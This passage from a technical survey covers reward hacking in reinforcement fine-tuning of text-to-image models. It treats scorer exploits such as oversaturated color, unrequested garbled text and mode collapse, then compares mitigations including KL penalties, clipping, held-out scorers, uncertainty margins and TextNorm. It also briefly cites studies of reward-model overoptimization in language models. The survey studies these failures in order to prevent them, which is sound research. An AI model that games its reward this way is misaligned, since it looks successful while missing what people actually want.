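Fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO removed three quarters of the original style coverage. The tuned models drew almost the same face for prompts that described different people, and produced their usual glossy look when the prompt asked for black and white. Chen and colleagues call this preference mode collapse and treat it as a form of reward hacking. Images became alike across prompts, and many also did not match their prompts. PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training, barely changed.

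More preference data does not remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a scorer to about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of AI models, and used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon leveled off and then fell. The same happened when they trained with PickScore. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the best checkpoint trained on the new scorer won only 51% of comparisons with the untuned model, and the best one trained on PickScore won 46%. For Ideogram 4, another recent model, the win rates were 27% and 33%.

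Adding rewards that check images against the prompt helped, but some exploits remained. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best model from this stage and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it made photorealistic images when the prompt asked for another style. For example, a prompt for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow produced a photorealistic scene.

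In blind votes on Arena, the same model still rated 1,190, against 1,133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means winning about 58% of direct comparisons. A model can therefore exploit its scorer on some prompts and still be better on average.

### Four rewards and a shared weakness

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model Janus-Pro separately on each of four rewards and tracked the other scores during each run. Janus-Pro is autoregressive and generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. The results are therefore evidence about the scorers more than about diffusion models.

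The four rewards were:

- HPS, the human preference score;
- GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check for the requested objects;
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and GDino together.

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Hong and colleagues show only the first 1,200 for HPS, because its scores began to collapse shortly afterward.

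Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and for agreement with the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM raised the targeted score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA (a measure of image quality). Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier but moderate gains. PickScore and two broader measures, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

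The HPS reward produced images with vivid, oversaturated colors but less accurate objects, and adding GDino did not fix this. GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. The HPS colors are therefore an exploit, while the other two rewards show signs of both failures.

All four runs also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove these, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images with the same prompt, where only one image in each pair contained artifacts. They checked how often each scorer rated the artifact-free image higher, counting a tie as half right.

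| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
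| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 53% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor's 42% is worse than guessing, so on images like these it would tend to reward the flawed one. GDino and ORM gave most pairs the same score, but when the scores differed, the unflawed image scored higher about three times in four. Training on them would mostly neither encourage nor discourage artifacts.

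The last row is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the reward:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question, using about 200 labeled images, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It finds images that the model misjudges with the current question, has a language model propose better wordings, and keeps those that best separate clean images from flawed ones. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the test pairs overlap with the labeled images, the 80% figure is somewhat optimistic.

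Hong and colleagues then repeated the training runs with ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o graded the realism of the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge:

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B model, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | | 0.55 | |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
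| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. It sometimes lowered the aesthetic grade, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 for the small model trained on HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated color. GPT-4o assigned these grades rather than human raters, but it is at least a different model from the one that supplied the reward.

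The table also does not fully support the claim that every reward caused hacking. On the 1B model, all four original rewards improved realism, as well as GPT-4o's grades for aesthetics and agreement with the prompt. The clearest case of reward hacking is the 7B model trained on HPS. Its aesthetic grade rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while its realism and agreement with the prompt fell below the untuned model's.

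### Checking with scorers left out of training

Researchers usually test for reward hacking by keeping one scorer out of training and checking whether its score stalls while the target reward keeps rising. The DRaFT researchers trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the target reward and PickScore rose together early in training, then PickScore stalled or fell. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a DRaFT run in which HPSv2.1 rose while other scores and visible image quality declined.

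A drop in the held-out score is a useful warning, but a rise is weaker evidence of real improvement, because the two scorers may make the same mistakes. Suppose that the target scorer is u + e₁ and the held-out scorer is u + e₂, where u is true quality and neither error is correlated with u. Weak optimization, meaning a tilt with a large β, then has these effects:

change in true quality ≈ Var(u) / β

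change in held-out score ≈ [Var(u) + Cov(e₁, e₂)] / β

If the errors are unrelated, the held-out score rises exactly as much as true quality. If quality and both errors have variance 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the held-out score rises 1.8 times as much as true quality. If the errors also tend to be higher for bad images, true quality can fall while the held-out score rises.

HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are likely to share errors because they all build on CLIP. If CLIP maps a normal hand and a six-fingered hand to almost the same vector, the aesthetic predictor will give them almost the same score. HPSv2 and PickScore use fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and fine-tuning can restore some of the lost detail, but only if that detail affects the preferences in the training data. ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP, and did better on artifacts than the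 CLIP-based scorers that Hong and colleagues tested. But MANIQA isn't built on CLIP either, and it did worst of all, so shared features can't fully explain the errors.

A different kind of check can catch what a preference scorer misses. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GenEval's object detector showed a large loss that PickScore and ImageReward did not. Large language models can also compare images, but they do not always agree. For the FLUX.2-dev model trained only on Ban and colleagues' preference scorer, the win rate against the original model was 51% according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 42% according to GPT-5.4. When PickScore was the target, the win rate was 46% according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 52% according to GPT-5.4.

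Human votes are the most direct test, but studies vary greatly in quality. Arena collects blind votes from many users on their own prompts. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the only judge was one of the authors, who compared images for 30 prompts. Even with an impartial judge, two equally good models could easily split 30 comparisons 19 to 11. Votes on single pairs of images are also a poor way to measure variety, so Sorokin and colleagues showed people whole rows of images.

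### Measuring variety and drift

A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot measure the variety of a model's images, because that requires comparing them with one another. Suppose the average of some score r(x) equaled a model's variety. A model that always produces the same image x has no variety, so r(x) would have to be zero. This holds for every image, so the average would be zero for every model, including varied ones. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) traces mode collapse in GRPO training to rewards that score each image separately.

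A held-out scorer has the same limit. It cannot detect that twelve good portraits show the same face, although it may detect that an image has the wrong style for its prompt. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore reports two measures of variety alongside the reward, one for near-duplicates and one for differences in the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. *ReNFT* (2026) generates 12 images for each of 100 prompts and averages the distance between every pair of images with the same prompt.

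These measures can also mislead. FID compares whole collections of images, so it can fail to detect that a model draws each prompt in only one way. A model that produces pure noise can score well on variety, so a variety score is informative only alongside a check on quality. A variety measure can itself be used as a training target. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) uses DreamSim during training, so it relies on three other variety measures as independent checks.

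*Beyond the Dirac Delta* also measures drift, by computing FID against the pretrained model's images instead of real photographs. Drift shows how much the images have changed, but not whether they have become better or worse. Black and colleagues' model had to move away from the original model's images to draw a dolphin riding a bike, which the original never managed. But one exploit in Ban and colleagues' audit, a few garbled words on a napkin, changes only a small part of the picture.

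## What a KL penalty toward the pretrained model achieves

A KL penalty is the standard way to limit how far a model drifts from its pretrained version during reward fine-tuning. In theory, it suppresses images that the pretrained model almost never produces, but it allows exploits that are only moderately rare. In practice, no method computes the divergence between the finished images of the fine-tuned and pretrained models, so developers use a substitute. How well the substitute works depends on the sampler, the penalty's weight and the length of training.

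### From finished images to denoising steps

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) is a policy gradient method much like DDPO, and its main addition is a KL penalty. The probability of a finished image takes too much compute to calculate, so the penalty compares the fine-tuned and pretrained models over whole denoising paths instead.

Let τ be a path from the starting noise x_T to the image x_0. The log ratio of a path's probabilities under the two models splits into one part for the image and one for the rest of the path given that image. Averaging over the tuned model's paths gives

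KL(p_θ(τ) || p_ref(τ)) = KL(p_θ(x_0) || p_ref(x_0)) + E[KL(p_θ(τ | x_0) || p_ref(τ | x_0))]

The last term is never negative, so the divergence between paths is an upper bound on the divergence between images. Both models start from the same noise, so the total is the average over paths of the summed divergences of the Gaussian steps, which have the same form as in Flow-GRPO:

KL_t = ‖μ_θ(x_t) − μ_ref(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

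With the DDPM sampler, the two means differ only because the denoisers' noise estimates differ. If b_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, and σ_t² = b_t, then

KL_t = b_t / (2(1 − b_t)(1 − a_t)) · ‖ε_θ − ε_ref‖²

For the original 1000-step schedule, the factor multiplying the squared difference is about 0.5 at the cleanest step and 0.01 at the noisiest. The same change in the denoiser's output therefore adds about 50 times more to the KL penalty near the end of sampling than at the start. Some implementations, such as that of Jena and colleagues, drop this factor and add up the squared differences, which penalizes changes to the noisy steps much more heavily than the KL divergence would.

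DPOK's gradient for the KL penalty is also incomplete. The tuned model affects the penalty through its predictions at each noisy image and through which noisy images the sampler visits. To save compute, DPOK differentiates only through the predictions, so the penalty does not discourage the tuned model from steering the sampler toward noisy images where its predictions differ from the pretrained model's.

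### The effect of the starting noise

The tilted distribution is the exact optimum when the penalty applies to finished images. A penalty on paths can have a different optimum, because fine-tuning does not change the distribution of the starting noise. For each starting noise z, the best the model can do is to tilt the images that z could become:

p(x_0 | z) = p_ref(x_0 | z) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(z), where Z(z) = E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | z]

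Averaging over all starting noises gives

p(x_0) = p_ref(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) · E[1/Z(z) | x_0]

where the expectation runs over the noises that could have led to x_0 under the pretrained model. This last factor is the bias.

Suppose half of all starting noises always become cats, the other half always become dogs, and the reward is 3β higher for cats. The tilted distribution is 95% cats, but the optimum under the path penalty is still 50% cats, because each starting noise can produce only one of the two animals. If the starting noise had no influence on the image, Z(z) would be the same for every z and the bias would disappear.

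*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to remove the bias. It fine-tunes with a "memoryless" sampler, which adds enough noise along the way to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. For the straight path of flow matching, the noise level is σ_t = √(2t/(1 − t)). Flow-GRPO's noise has the same form but is half as large. Adjoint Matching then carries the reward's gradient backward along each path, using the pretrained model's dynamics, and trains the velocity to match the result. Afterward, the tuned model can use a deterministic sampler again.

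*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the path-penalized objective has a tilted distribution as its optimum. The proof lets the distribution of starting noise change, which real fine-tuning does not. The resulting error should be small because *PRDP* uses the DDPM sampler, which is already nearly memoryless, since the noising process it reverses leaves almost nothing of the original image. The method trains the model on pairs of paths for the same prompt until the difference between their log ratios equals the difference in their rewards divided by β.

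The bias can even help. If an exploit arises from only one starting noise in a thousand, a path penalty keeps its share of samples at or below one in a thousand, however small β is. But the penalty equally restricts good images that arise from few starting noises.

### Clipping limits each update

The clipping in DDPO and Flow-GRPO limits only individual updates, so it does not replace a KL penalty. If the model's predictions move away from the pretrained model's by the same small amount in the same direction for 1,000 batches, every update can stay within the clipping range. The KL penalty, however, ends up a million times larger than it was after the first batch, because it depends on the square of the total distance from the pretrained model's predictions.

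Clipping is mainly meant to keep training stable. In tests reported in *PRDP*, both DDPO and PRDP were unstable without it, even with only 45 prompts. With clipping, PRDP was stable both on the 45 prompts and on a set of about 100,000. DDPO became stable on the 45 prompts but still failed on the larger set, where each prompt came up about five times, too rarely to estimate its average score.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025) found that clipping in Flow-GRPO does not work as intended. The upper limit on the probability ratio should stop training from reinforcing high-scoring images too strongly, and the lower limit should stop it from suppressing low-scoring ones too strongly. In the runs it examined, the upper limit never took effect, and the lower limit took effect mainly at the last denoising step. Clipping therefore did not restrain updates toward high-scoring images, including those that exploited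 the scorer.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, derive why the ratio is a poor guide. If an update moves the mean of a denoising step by d, the log of the ratio is

log w_t = εᵀd/σ − ‖d‖²/(2σ²)

where ε is the random noise that the sampler happened to draw. The second term is −K, where K is the KL divergence between the old and new steps. The first term averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(2K). So whether the limit applies depends partly on luck, and the ratios tend to fall below 1. When K is 0.02, the log ratio is −0.02 give or take 0.2, which is nearly symmetric. When K is 8, it is −8 give or take 4, and it exceeds zero only about 2% of the time.

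GRPO-Guard corrects the ratios for this shift, so both limits take effect about equally often at every step. Human raters compared 100 pairs of images per task, on GenEval and text rendering, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality to that of the uncorrected methods. Flow-DPPO instead computes K exactly, which is easy for Gaussian steps. It skips an update only if K is already above a threshold and the update appears to push the model further from its previous version.

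Better control of each update also reduced the total drift in most settings. Ping and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on four rewards together, and its KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.0038 with Flow-GRPO, 0.0033 with GRPO-Guard and 0.0025 with Flow-DPPO. When they trained only on GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, preference scores on unrelated prompts rose and then fell, but they fell less with Flow-DPPO. So poor clipping can cause some of the damage that researchers blame on a missing KL penalty.

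### Evidence that the penalty helps

*PRDP* varied the penalty's weight while training on the LAION aesthetic score, an easily exploited reward that ignores the prompt. Each method trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 animal names for 250 rounds, with 512 scored images per round.

| Model | Aesthetic score (target) | PickScore (held out) | HPSv2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.49 | 0.2155 | 0.2836 |
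| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.1989 | 0.2629 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2038 | 0.2647 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2199 | 0.2794 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2212 | 0.2841 |

The models trained with DDPO and with PRDP at β = 0.1 produced similar images regardless of the prompt. With PRDP at β = 10, the aesthetic score still rose by almost two points, and both held-out scores ended slightly above those of the original model. This is good evidence that a strong enough penalty prevents the worst failure. But the comparison does not include DDPO's held-out scores when its aesthetic score passed 7.45, so stopping DDPO early might have worked as well. The comparison also has no measure of image variety.

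The values of β in the table are not comparable with those in other papers, because the published code averages the log ratio over 50 denoising steps instead of summing it. A β of 10 there corresponds to 0.2 in the formula for the tilted distribution. PRDP's main experiments used values of 3 × 10⁻⁵ or less. After the same conversion, a β of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would multiply the odds of one image over another by more than e^16,000 if its HPSv2 score were only 0.01 higher. A penalty that weak has almost no effect on the target distribution, so in those runs the model must have stayed near its starting point mainly because of clipping and the end of training.

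Fan and colleagues tested DPOK with and without its KL penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", using ImageReward as the reward. With the penalty, both ImageReward and the held-out aesthetic score were high. Without it, some images had oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. In larger runs with the penalty, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts, and the aesthetic score rose by 0.04 in both. They compared these larger runs only with the original model, so the results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

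Fan and colleagues also tried a penalty in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a fixed set of the pretrained model's images, weighted by reward. The penalty repaired some flaws but generally lowered ImageReward scores. They suggest that it works differently in this setting because it applies only to the fixed images. In reinforcement learning, it applies to the tuned model's new images, which is where exploits appear.

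Flow-GRPO provides the most informative comparison, because its runs with and without the penalty reached the same reward. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, and both versions reached 95%. The DeQA score for image quality fell from 4.07 before training to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When they trained on PickScore instead, the model without the penalty began producing similar images for different seeds. The penalized runs took longer to reach high rewards.

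*GRPO-Guard* also found that a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 made Flow-GRPO learn much more slowly on text rendering. With the same penalty, GRPO-Guard's corrected clipping gave faster learning and a higher held-out quality score than ordinary clipping.

A penalty can help even when developers care only about the rewards. Ping and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on GenEval2, CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 together, using three penalty weights. A weight of 0.001 limited an early surge in PickScore and HPSv2, and the model finished with a higher GenEval2 score than without a penalty and no lower score on the other rewards. They describe the early surge as reward hacking. However, all four scores were training targets, so the result shows a better balance among the rewards but doesn't show whether people would prefer the images.

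Some models do well without a KL penalty. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained FUDOKI, a discrete flow model that builds an image from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. With no KL penalty, its GenEval score rose from 61% to 93% in one run, and its PickScore rose from 20.87 to 23.00 in another. Scorers not used in training showed no evident reward hacking, though most such scorers can't measure variety.

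### Choosing the strength

Jena and colleagues found that the right penalty weight depends on the model. They used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, separately on PickScore and HPSv2, with eight weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced high-quality images at a weight of 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at weights where SDXL worked well. Each weight needs its own training run of 32 GPU-hours, so finding a good one takes a lot of compute.

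The breakdown probably happened because the penalty's own gradient made training unstable. Over-optimization can't explain it, because a larger KL weight should keep the model closer to the pretrained one, which makes ordinary images.

The test also used an unusually limited form of the penalty. Jena and colleagues used DRaFT-1, which passes the gradients of both the reward and the penalty through only the last denoising step. The penalty therefore had little direct influence on the earlier steps that produce most of the variety. A penalty on every step might have worked better.

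LoRA scaling, the option in DRaFT to shrink the change in weights after training, avoids these repeated runs:

θ = θ_base + s · θ_LoRA, with s between 0 and 1

Jena and colleagues show that scaling the weight change from fine-tuning by a factor s is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights. Near the trained solution, the loss is approximately quadratic with curvature H. Adding the penalty α(θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base) moves the minimum back toward the pretrained model, keeping a fraction s = 1/(1 + α) of the weight change. For example, α = 1 halves the change. The argument holds only near the trained solution, and the pretrained model may be far from it.

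At a given reward, LoRA scaling usually kept more variety than the KL penalty did on models trained with PickScore, but the KL penalty usually kept more on models trained with HPSv2.

### Changes that users want

Both methods also have a weakness that Jena and colleagues, following earlier work, call reference mismatch. The penalty discourages all differences between the tuned model's images and the pretrained model's, including those people may want.

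KL can be a poor way to distinguish a uniform change in style from a loss of variety, and it can even penalize the change in style more. In a one-dimensional example where the pretrained model's images follow N(0, 1), shifting them all by one standard deviation preserves their variety but gives a KL of 0.50 nats. Halving the standard deviation while keeping the same mean removes much of the variety but gives a KL of only 0.32 nats.

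Jena and colleagues propose a measure that ignores such shifts. It compares the eigenvalues of the two models' feature covariances, which describe how widely the images spread in each direction, and disregards the average and the orientation. The measure would be zero for the shift in the example. But it would also miss a harmful shift, such as a scorer making every portrait equally glossy without reducing the spread of features.

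An example from Fan and colleagues shows why fine-tuning has to move the model some distance from the pretrained one. For the prompt "Four roses", the pretrained model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. Most users would mean the flowers. After training with ImageReward, the model drew flowers, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

Jena and colleagues' alternative, annealed importance guidance (AIG), uses the two models at different stages of sampling. At each step, the sampler follows a weighted average of their scores:

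γ(t) · (pretrained model's score) + (1 − γ(t)) · (tuned model's score)

Here γ(t), which is not the guidance scale, falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, so the pretrained model determines the broad layout and the tuned model adds the style and detail. ImageReFL divides the steps similarly. AIG needs no further training, and users can adjust the schedule.

On models trained with PickScore, AIG gave more variety at a given reward than either the KL penalty or LoRA scaling. The advantage was smaller on models trained with HPSv2. In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine images. They found AIG's images more varied and of higher quality than the DRaFT model's, and no worse at matching the prompt. The study compared AIG only with DRaFT without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether people prefer AIG to a well-chosen KL penalty.

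AIG assumes that a high-scoring image lies close to the layout the pretrained model produces. That is reasonable for style, but Jena and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for the number or position of objects. If that layout has three wolves, the last few steps can't easily add a fourth.

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, tested AIG with the CLIP score as the reward on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", many of which the pretrained model handles badly. On the hardest prompts, 17.5% of AIG's images passed a fixed CLIP threshold, compared with 78.3% for their own method, iADD.

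### A different training procedure

iADD does not depend on a KL penalty. It limits change by training only 5 of the 20 denoising steps at first, spread over the whole process, and then adding more in stages. During training, it also denoises four versions of each image and resamples them partway, as the particle methods for frozen models do.

Neupane and colleagues compared it with DPOK-style training, holding either the reward or the variety fixed. They measured variety with a version of the Inception score, which also rises with image quality.

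| Method | CLIP score at matched variety | Inception score at matched reward | Success on hardest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 0.358 | 1.286 | 28% |
| iADD with a KL penalty | 0.380 | 1.300 | 56% |

iADD reportedly did better still without the penalty. In a separate evaluation, that version had a CLIP score of 0.383, an Inception score of 1.304 and a success rate of 78% on the hardest prompts. The CLIP and Inception scores are barely higher than those with the penalty, and they don't come from the same matched comparison. The difference on the hardest prompts is much larger, which fits the theory, because a KL penalty discourages good images that the pretrained model rarely makes.

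The training procedure therefore affected the balance between reward and variety more than the penalty did. Neupane and colleagues computed the reward and variety scores from CLIP features, so both may miss the same aspects of an image. Forty human raters preferred iADD to DDPO and another method without a KL penalty, but they did not compare it with DPOK. iADD achieved the better balance but used more compute, taking 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a CLIP score that DDPO reached in 2.6.

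### A better trade-off or an earlier stop

In one idealized case, a KL penalty does nothing that early stopping couldn't do. Suppose that each round of training without a penalty multiplies the probability of every image by exp(η r(x)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After n rounds, the model's distribution is

p_n(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(nη r(x))

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(nη). Training without a penalty therefore passes through the same distributions that different penalty weights would produce, so choosing β is equivalent to choosing when to stop training.

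*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a similar result for language models. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, fitted smaller proxy models to its ratings, and trained a language model against the proxies. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty's effect on the gold score resembled that of early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

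Later work on language models also found that a KL penalty alone is not enough to prevent over-optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality rose and then fell in DPO and similar methods, whose loss includes a pull toward the original model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that combining a small KL penalty with an ensemble of reward models prevented over-optimization without reducing performance. The ensemble makes any one model's errors harder to exploit.

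The Flow-GRPO results differ from Gao and colleagues' finding. Runs with and without the KL penalty reached the same GenEval score, but the runs with it produced much better images. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping.

The idealized case suggests why. In that case, two images with the same reward keep their relative proportions, so training replaces sharp images with blurry ones only if blur raises the reward. Real training, however, changes weights the network uses for every image. If sharp and blurry apples both pass the object detector's test, the model can drift toward blurry ones by accident, and the reward does not correct this. A KL penalty counteracts the drift because blur adds divergence without adding reward.

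The penalty has no such advantage when the damage itself raises the score. If garish colors score higher, the reward encourages them while the penalty discourages them, and β only determines how garish the images become. The aesthetic experiment with PRDP looks closer to this case. As β rose from 0.1 to 10, the held-out scores recovered, but the target score fell from 9.70 to 7.45.

A KL penalty can therefore improve the trade-off by preventing damage that earns no reward. When the scorer rewards an error, the penalty mainly determines how far the model exploits it.

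## Other ways to keep the search where the scorer is reliable

A KL penalty keeps a fine-tuned model near images that are likely under the pretrained model. But the scorer is reliable only near the images that people rated, which are a different and much smaller set. For example, Stable Diffusion can draw a weather map or a page from a repair manual. Such pictures are ordinary under p_ref, so a KL penalty barely discourages them. But the LAION aesthetic predictor was probably trained on few pictures like them, so its scores for them are unreliable.

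The pretrained model is also unreliable on images unlike its own training data. The usual KL penalty compares the tuned model's predictions with the pretrained model's, so it is least informative once the tuned model's images are far from that data.

Many researchers have looked for better ways to limit reward hacking. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports more than 200 papers building on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, and reward hacking is one of its main categories. The proposals change the score, the choice of images to penalize, the reference model, or the quantity the penalty measures.

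### Subtracting the scorer's uncertainty

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways fine-tuning can go wrong when a developer has only a fixed set of rated examples, as often happens in biology. The model may produce invalid designs, such as proteins that could not exist, or valid designs that the scorer overrates because they are unlike the rated examples. A KL penalty addresses the first problem but not the second. A penalty on the scorer's uncertainty discourages unfamiliar designs, but it does not use the pretrained model's information about which designs are valid.

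Their method, BRAID, uses both. It subtracts a margin g(x), which should be at least as large as the scorer's error, and maximizes

E[r(x) − g(x)] − β KL(p_θ || p_ref)

The optimum is the tilted distribution with r − g in place of r. In the earlier three-class example, one image in 10,000 was an exploit that scored 10 but had a true quality of 2, and at β = 0.5 exploits made up 57% of the target. If the margin g is 4 for exploits, half of the scorer's error, and zero for everything else, their share falls to about 0.05% and mean true quality rises from 3.47 to 5.45.

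Uehara and colleagues estimate the margin g in two ways. In the first, they use the scorer's last layer as features and make g large for designs whose features differ from those of the rated examples. In the second, they train several scorers on random resamples of the ratings and use the lowest score as r − g.

BRAID also comes with a guarantee. Let u(x) be true quality, let J(p) = E_p[u] − β KL(p || p_ref), and let p̂ be BRAID's optimum. If |r(x) − u(x)| ≤ g(x) for every valid design, then for any other distribution π,

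J(p̂) ≥ J(π) − 2 E_π[g]

The proof uses the fact that r − g always lies between u − 2g and u. The upper bound implies that J(p̂) is at least the value of BRAID's objective at p̂. Since p̂ maximizes that objective, this value is at least the objective's value at π. The lower bound implies that the value at π is at least J(π) − 2 E_π[g].

This bound doesn't include the uncertainty about BRAID's own designs. Without the margin, the same argument gives a loss of up to E_π[g] + E_p̂[g], and the second term can be very large because optimization favors designs that the scorer overrates.

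Uehara and colleagues state the bound in terms of the rated data, whose distribution they call p_off:

J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ 2 √C_π · √E_{p_off}[g²]

Here C_π is the largest ratio between a design's probability under π and its probability under p_off. BRAID therefore does almost as well as any alternative that the ratings cover well. If π produces designs outside the rated set, C_π is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. When the scorer is linear in a fixed set of features, a refined bound requires only that the rated data vary in the same feature directions as π. This allows BRAID to beat the best rated example if the scorer extrapolates correctly.

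The weak point is the assumption that g is at least as large as the scorer's error everywhere. Several scorers trained on resamples of one dataset will disagree where ratings are scarce, but they will share any bias in the ratings. If the raters gave too much credit for vivid color, all the scorers will too, and g will be too small for vividly colored images.

Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on about 700,000 DNA sequences with measured activity in cells and about 300,000 RNA sequences with measured protein-production activity. They withheld the top 5% of the DNA sequences and the top 40% of the RNA sequences from the scorer, and judged new designs with a separate network trained on other data. Fine-tuning with both the margin and a KL penalty gave better designs than fine-tuning with the same KL penalty alone. Both fine-tuning methods did better than methods that condition a diffusion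 model on a high reward, including the guidance method of Yuan and colleagues.

BRAID also did better in a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that test is less independent. The scorer was trained on AVA photographs, which come from dpchallenge.com, and the judge, the LAION predictor, was trained partly on photographs from the same site. Both work on CLIP vectors. To catch models that ignored the prompt, the team gave an image a score of zero if LLaVA could not find the requested object. The team also chose the margin strength and training length by querying the judge a limited number of times, which a developer with only a fixed dataset could not do.

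### Comparing the prompt with near misses

With a ready-made scorer, a developer may have no access to its ratings or last-layer features. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, estimate confidence from the scores alone. Their method, TextNorm, has a language model write prompts that resemble the original c but mean something else. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". The new reward compares the image's score for the real prompt with its scores for the alternatives c_1, …, c_m:

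exp(r(x, c)/τ) / [exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σ_j exp(r(x, c_j)/τ)]

The constant τ controls how much a given difference in score affects the new reward. Suppose τ = 0.2 and one image scores 1.2 for the real prompt and 1.1 and 1.0 for two alternatives. Its new reward is 0.51. Another image scores only 0.9 for the real prompt, but 0.2 and 0.1 for the alternatives, so its new reward is 0.95. The first image had the higher original score for the real prompt, although its scores for the alternatives were almost as high.

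Kim and colleagues then combine the rewards from ImageReward and PickScore. They either average the two rewards or subtract a penalty proportional to their variance, which lowers the reward for images on which the scorers disagree.

To test this, Kim and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each of 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched its prompt. They then measured how often a scorer ranked a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt. On prompts that specify a number of objects, TextNorm did so 81% of the time, PickScore 73% and ImageReward 66%. Over all prompts, PickScore alone reached 76%. Comparing with the language model's alternatives raised this to 78%, and adding the second scorer raised it to 82%, so most of the gain came from combining scorers. Comparing with random prompts lowered it to 64%. The results may be slightly optimistic because τ and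 the variance penalty were lightly tuned on these same images.

They then fine-tuned models for 30 prompts and asked people to compare the images. After supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm's images won about twice as many comparisons on prompt agreement as they lost, and their quality was similar or slightly better. After reinforcement learning with DDPO, TextNorm's advantage in prompt agreement was larger, but its image quality was worse than with the other rewards.

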